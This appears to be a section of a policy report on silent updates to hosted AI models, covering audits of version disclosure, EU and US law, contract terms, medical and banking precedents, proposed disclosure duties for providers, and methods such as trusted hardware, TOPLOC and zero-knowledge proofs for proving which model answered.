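Suppose that a provider did publish a calibration curve. A deployer could use it only if it knew that the curve described the model now answering its requests. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examined this link in the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting providers. Its criterion, which it calls a chain of custody, has three parts:

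- The published evaluation identifies the exact version tested.
- The endpoint shows customers which version is serving them.
- The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one's scope.

None of the 13 met the full criterion. All three parts matter to a deployer. Without the first, the published curve might describe an internal version that customers never receive. Without the second, the deployer can't tell whether it is using the version tested. Without the third, it can't tell whether a change to the system prompt or a filter has made the curve out of date.

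Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with a somewhat different sample and criterion. In their example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but its endpoint offers dated snapshots, and nothing in the report connects the two sets of names. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released snapshot. It reported testing the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions, including versions with the safeguards removed.

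Both audits cover only public documents. A provider may keep exact internal records, or give large customers information under contract, that neither audit could count. One person did the scoring in *Silent Updates*, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The paper credits six of the seven hosts with three of the four criteria, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that two of the criteria were each met by only one host. The counts for individual practices are therefore more useful than the total scores.

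The ICML audit also included four small tests of deployed models. The first examined replies that redirect an unsafe request without refusing it, which a simple count of refusals would miss. The second compared endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3, and the third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in all four tests, but the researchers could not trace the variation to a cause. A difference over 30 days might come from new weights, a changed filter or rounding differences caused by server load. The tests did not measure confidence, so they don't show that calibration changed.

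### European Union

The EU's AI Act gives "provider" and "deployer" different meanings from the ones usual in this subject. A company that builds a system on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is the "provider" of that system, and whoever uses the system is a "deployer". The insurance firm would probably be both. The company that supplies the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 53 sets out its duties.

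Article 53 requires model providers to give downstream firms documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats and training data. The list does not mention calibration or confidence. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. The Act as adopted gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

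An unannounced change in calibration would therefore probably not violate Article 53 by itself. It could if the provider's documentation made a claim about calibration that the update made false, because the provider would then have failed to keep the documentation current. A downstream firm could also argue that badly overconfident answers are a limitation it needed to understand. That reading is plausible, but the Act doesn't state it explicitly.

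Article 53 of the EU AI Act may not cover many of the changes that outsiders have detected, because most of those changes were made by hosts of open-weight models. A host that only serves another company's model is arguably not that model's provider. The Act also exempts developers of many free and open-source models from the duty to document them for downstream firms, unless the model poses systemic risk.

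The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to update their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep the earlier documentation. They also agree to answer downstream firms' requests for necessary information, normally within 14 days, so a firm that suspects an update can ask the provider about it. Most standard contracts don't include such a commitment.

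The Code does not define a change in calibration as relevant, so a signatory that did not disclose one would probably not have broken its commitment unless its documentation already covered calibration. Abraham and Bucknall criticise European rules more broadly for using phrases such as "material change" without tying them to measurable behaviour. The Commission's guidelines do include a numerical threshold, but it is based on computing power and mainly concerns fine-tuning, whereas updating a system prompt uses almost no computing power.

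The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets emergency care. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the example firm's car and home claims would probably fall outside it. For a system on the list, three articles matter:

- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and a statement of its accuracy in the instructions for use.
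- Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker of the system and the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply.
- Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

Articles 15 and 72 place their duties on the maker of the high-risk system. If a silent update made a rented model overconfident, the maker's stated accuracy could become wrong and its system non-compliant, even though the model's supplier had broken neither article. The monitoring methods described earlier would help the maker meet Article 72.

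Article 25 is the most promising of the three for anyone who wants notice of updates, because it also binds the supplier. A maker that needs to know about updates to keep its accuracy statement true has a good argument that notice is necessary information. A supplier that agreed to give notice and didn't would have broken the agreement. But the article doesn't list notice of updates, so a supplier whose agreement omits it might not be obliged to give it.

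Under the Act as adopted, most rules for high-risk AI were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text shows which dates now apply.

### United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

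A model that becomes overconfident about insurance claims falls well outside that definition. A provider that altered calibration without notice would violate SB 53 only if the same update counted as a substantial modification and the provider published no report. A published report would not have to mention calibration. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, so a deployer could not sue for them.

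Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's approach more closely and take effect on 1 January 2027. A provider therefore could not violate it by changing a model in 2026. After that date, New York is likely to treat model changes as California does. The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but a loss of calibration would not normally count as one.

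The most relevant federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices, including statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. A provider could break this rule by promising a fixed snapshot and secretly replacing it, or by calling its model calibrated while knowing that an update had made this false. A provider that promised nothing about stability or calibration would be much safer, since silence is deceptive only when it leaves a misleading impression. The commission enforces the rule, and customers cannot sue under it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which makes the future of acts like SB 53 less certain. The order did not require providers to announce model changes.

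### Terms of service

For most deployers, the contract matters more than these statutes, and standard contracts guarantee little about the quality of answers. Google's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets targets for latency and monthly uptime (99.5% for the main methods). A model could meet both targets while reporting badly inflated confidence.

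Standard terms also usually let the provider change the service. Google Cloud's terms have long allowed commercially reasonable updates, with notice of changes that materially affect a customer if that customer has subscribed to such notices. Under terms like these, a provider that changed a model's calibration without notice would probably not be in breach unless the customer could show a material effect or point to a more specific promise. Anthropic's statement that the model behind an ID never changes is specific enough to be useful, but whether it is legally binding depends on whether the customer's contract incorporates the documentation.

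Some providers' terms restrict the tests that would reveal a change. Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but of those six, only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which should not stop an insurance firm from checking its own claims. The risk is greater for researchers and for companies that sell AI tools. In 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Together AI, the host that discloses most about precision, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms. A deployer that plans to publish its calibration results or share them with other customers should get written permission first.

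## What should providers have to disclose?

Deployers most need an identifier that changes with every update that could alter a model's answers, and a dated notice of what kind of change was made. Both take little effort to provide and reveal little, and the best objections to disclosure apply mainly to more demanding requirements. US regulators have already dealt with models that change after a hospital or bank has bought them, although the rules for hospital software and bank models both became weaker in 2026.

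### Planned changes to medical devices

The maker of an AI-based medical device may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time it makes a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission for future changes in advance. In its final guidance, the FDA (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
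- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. It has to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, the maker of a sepsis score might plan to refit the calibration intercept and slope every quarter. Its protocol could require at least 200 new sepsis cases, a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 on patients held back for testing, and a new version number for every release.

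An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later pointed out that its maker had used a change control plan for future modifications.

McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that an authorised plan covers only the changes it describes, and that the maker must carry them out as described. If a device is built on a rented language model, a silent update would probably fall outside the plan, because the device maker neither described nor tested it. The maker would have to host the model itself or get the provider to promise not to change it.

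A provider of general-purpose models could publish a similar plan without anyone's permission. It would list the routine changes the provider makes, the tests each one must pass, and the results that would lead to a notice.

### Labels for hospital software

Many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of devices. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the release date and any revision dates, so a hospital could find out when its sepsis score last changed.

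The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the requirement, is now removing it. Its new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, came out in October and ends the requirement on 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but only part of that comes from removing the labels, because the rule also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

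ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit when it proposed the change.

Most of the public comments on the labels opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. Such a team might read a label once before a purchase and again after an update, so low use at the bedside is a poor measure of a label's value.

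Hospitals can still demand the same facts by contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. A large hospital group may get them, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. A federal rule gave both the same information.

### Models that banks buy

US bank regulators make banks responsible for checking the models they buy. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued in April 2026. It allows for vendors withholding their code, data and methods, but the bank should still learn how the model was designed and how well it performs, then keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The guidance mentions recalibration as one remedy when a model deviates persistently. It also allows a bank to use its own monitoring to justify adjusting a vendor's output,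 as a deployer does with a recalibration map.

The 2011 guidance that it replaced was more demanding. Regulators expected banks to obtain evidence from vendors about how they had developed a model, validate the model independently and have contingency plans in case the vendor's service was disrupted, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't explicitly call for contingency plans. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

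The biggest gap here is that the guidance excludes generative AI. It covers a vendor's conventional credit score but not a rented language model that does the same job. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information on how banks use such models.

In November 2026 the same office gave its examiners a framework (OCC, 2026) for what it calls "super intelligence", its current term for AI in general. The framework has sections on vendor risk and performance monitoring, but according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, says separate 2023 guidance on third-party risk still governs the models those firms rent.

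All of these documents are directed at the bank. A bank that wants to be told about model updates has to persuade the provider to agree, and a provider with thousands of other customers may refuse.

### Six possible duties

The six duties below are listed roughly from least to most demanding. The insurance firm from the earlier examples illustrates how useful each would be.

Providers would have to return an identifier with every answer and change it whenever outputs can change. The identifier would have to cover system prompts, filters and serving software as well as the weights. When the firm relied on checking 5% of its accepted claims, it accepted about 156 extra wrong claims before it noticed the silent update. With a reliable identifier, its software could send claims to clerks from the first response with a new identifier and run the replay set the same day. Cai and colleagues suggest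 that providers publish exact model versions, including details of quantization. The audit presented at the ICML conference in 2026 also included visible versions in its criterion.

A dated notice would also give the kind of change, whether new weights, lower precision, a different system prompt or filter, new routing, or new serving software. The firm could use the date to decide which labels to discard before refitting its map, and the kind of change to decide what to check first. After a change in precision, it should suspect that the answers themselves have got worse. After a change to a safety filter, it might first count how many claims the model now refuses to assess. The revision dates in the hospital labels are a precedent, although they didn't have to come with an explanation.

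If the provider published calibration results for each version, the firm could provisionally correct its map before it had any labels of its own. Suppose the calibration slope for the raw confidence on a public test fell from 0.5 to 0.25. The firm could halve the slope of its own map, which would turn 0.909 into 0.759, the correct figure in the example. This would overcorrect if the update had affected insurance claims less than the public test. Even then, at a stated confidence of 0.909, the provisional map would be closer to the truth than the old one if the firm's own slope had fallen by more than about 30%, from 0.5 to below 0.35. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue more generally that calibration should be a main criterion when researchers evaluate language models.

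During an overlap period, the provider would keep the old version running beside the new one. The firm could keep accepting the old model's answers, since its map still fits that model, while sending the same claims to the new one. A clerk's finding about a claim would count as a label for both versions. At 20 checks a day, the firm could finish an audit of 384 claims in just over 19 days. The hospitals that kept version 1 of Epic's sepsis model running in the background had this advantage. The contingency plans in the 2011 bank guidance served a related purpose, but they relied on the bank's own preparation. The provider would have to reserve expensive hardware for a model that fewer and fewer customers use.

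If providers gave auditors access to log probabilities, an independent body could run the cheapest test for model changes and publish any alarms. The firm would benefit even without access of its own, because the auditor could catch a provider that changed the model but kept the same identifier. Cai and colleagues go further and suggest that providers return log probabilities routinely.

Reporting faults found afterwards is the most demanding duty, because the provider has to look for its own mistakes and then admit them. Suppose a fault sends 16% of the firm's requests to the worse model while the firm accepts 10,000 claims at 0.909. About 1,600 of those claims would be affected, and 386 of them would be wrong. If the provider identified the affected requests, the firm could recheck those 1,600 claims and find an error in about one of every four, compared with about one of every nine if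 it chose claims at random. Anthropic voluntarily published an account of its 2025 faults.

Providers should send the notice to customers as well as to a regulator. The US agency that runs Medicare tested AI tools for approving treatment in advance, and within three months it had sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency did not announce the demands, and the records became public through a lawsuit.

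### The providers' case

If a provider learns that a certain prompt makes its model help with cyberattacks, it has to fix the weakness within hours. Announcing the fix beforehand would help attackers find the weakness, and keeping the old version available for an overlap period would let them keep exploiting it. Providers therefore shouldn't have to give advance notice or an overlap for every update. This objection has little force against notice afterwards, which could give the date and the general kind of change without describing the weakness. If the notice came three days late, the firm, at 100 claims a day, would already have accepted 300 claims, with about 45 extra errors. With a new identifier, the firm could detect the change sooner, while an attacker would learn only that something had changed.

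Providers also change their serving systems constantly. Requests to one OpenAI model name, for example, returned nearly four new configuration codes a day. If providers sent a notice for each new code, customers would learn nothing from the notices. A workable duty therefore needs a materiality threshold, a size of effect below which no notice is necessary.

A provider could test each release on five kinds of question, with 1,000 of each, and give notice if average overconfidence changed by more than 2 percentage points on any kind. If 4% of answers switch between right and wrong at random, the 95% margin of error for each kind is about 1.2 points. Fewer than 1 in 100 releases that don't change overconfidence would then trigger a notice.

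The provider would have to compare each release with the last version it announced, not with the previous release. Otherwise, ten changes of half a point in the same direction could add up to 5 points without triggering a notice. Such a threshold would also give a measurable meaning to "material change", a phrase Abraham and Bucknall criticise in existing rules.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern for the stronger duties. Precision and routing affect a provider's costs, so publishing them could help competitors work out its margins. Log probabilities can help a competitor train a cheaper copy of the model. That is a good reason not to give them to every customer, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor bound by confidentiality. The concern hardly applies to an identifier. The broad categories in a dated notice would also reveal little, and Together AI already publishes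 the precision of the models it hosts.

Published calibration results have a different problem, which is that a general test may not show how well calibrated a model is on a customer's task. Further training of one open-weight model changed its calibration on mathematics but barely affected its calibration on factual questions. A provider could report both results accurately, and the insurance firm still wouldn't know how well calibrated the model is on claims. Providers might also train their models to do well on the published test, although an independent body could reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret. A firm can use published results as a warning and a starting point, but they can't replace checks on its own cases, so it should still run its replay set when the results are good.

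The last objection is that customers ignore frequent notices. This objection has political force because it led ONC to remove the hospital labels. It is a good argument against sending people long emails, but if the notice is machine-readable, software can hold back automatic approvals and start a replay set without anyone reading it. Someone at the insurance firm would need to get involved only if the replay results changed.

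Voluntary disclosure also exposes providers that publish calibration figures to more legal risk than competitors that publish nothing, because the figures can later be challenged as misleading. Requiring all providers to disclose would remove this disadvantage. The requirement could also protect providers that report faults promptly, so that they would be no worse off than if they had stayed silent.

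### When a reseller stands in between

A deployer often has no contract with the company that developed the model. It may get the model through a hosting company, a gateway that chooses between hosts, or a software vendor that has built someone else's model into its product. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* warns that most banks' third-party risk procedures were not designed to cover suppliers that far down the chain.

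The duty to disclose should fall first on whoever makes the change, because nobody else is certain to know about it. The developer of an open-weight model can't announce that a host has reduced the model's precision. A law that applied only to developers would miss many of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected.

The company that the deployer pays should also have to pass on what it learns from its own suppliers. Suppose an insurance software vendor rents a model from a host, and the model's developer announces an update. Only the vendor knows which insurers use the model, so it should have to tell them, and its contract with the host should entitle it to notice of updates. Delays can add up along the chain. If three companies each take up to five days to pass on a notice, it could reach the insurer 15 days late.

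A combined identifier would avoid that delay. The host would attach the developer's version and a code for its own configuration to each answer, and the vendor would add a code for its prompts and filters. The insurer's software could then react as soon as any part changed. The companies could scramble the parts into a single code to keep details private, but the insurer wouldn't know which company to ask about a change. A vendor that can't get an identifier from its supplier should say so in the contract, so the insurer knows it has to rely on its own tests.

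### Proving which model answered

A dishonest or careless provider could change a model without changing its identifier. Outside tests can catch some of these cases, but stronger evidence has to come from the provider's own machines. There are three main methods for getting it.

Trusted hardware runs the model in an isolated part of the chip. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. A deployer can detect a silent update by comparing today's hash with yesterday's, without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust defence against a provider that swaps models. However, providers have to adopt it, and outsiders can't tell what the hash covers unless the software is open to inspection.

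The deployer must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre. In 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that make such signatures credible. This is a weakness when the provider being checked owns the servers.

TOPLOC, a scheme the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, uses the model's internal values as a fingerprint. As the model generates text, the server records the largest values in the model's last hidden layer and returns them in compressed form. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is faster than generating the text again because the model can process all the tokens at once. In Prime Intellect's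 tests, the scheme detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms.

Checking a TOPLOC fingerprint requires the model's weights, so a deployer using a closed model would have to rely on the provider or a trusted auditor to do it. The fingerprint also shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the claimed model over it once to produce the fingerprint. A checker can partly guard against this by testing whether the claimed model would have been likely to choose those words.

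A zero-knowledge proof avoids both limits in principle. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to particular weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that those weights produced a certain output, and anyone can check the proof. However, creating a proof takes a lot of computing time. The 2024 paper introducing the zkLLM system reports that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes.

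| Method | Reported cost | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | 3% less output per second with 64 requests at once, 15% less with one, and a 9% to 16% longer wait for the first token | The signed hash and trust in the chip |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, plus one pass through the model for each check | A copy of the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | Up to 15 minutes to create a proof of less than 200 kilobytes | The proof and the published commitment |

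The hardware figures come from Cai and colleagues, who tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. A busy provider would care most about the 3% figure, but the results might differ for a large model spread over many processors.

Checking a random sample of claims would make the slow methods more practical. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 claims would take 2,500 hours on one machine of the kind zkLLM used, while proofs for a random 100 would take 25. If a provider had swapped the model for 5% of requests, 100 checks would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the checker had chosen. The proofs would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and routing rules, because the provider could otherwise change the answers without changing the weights.
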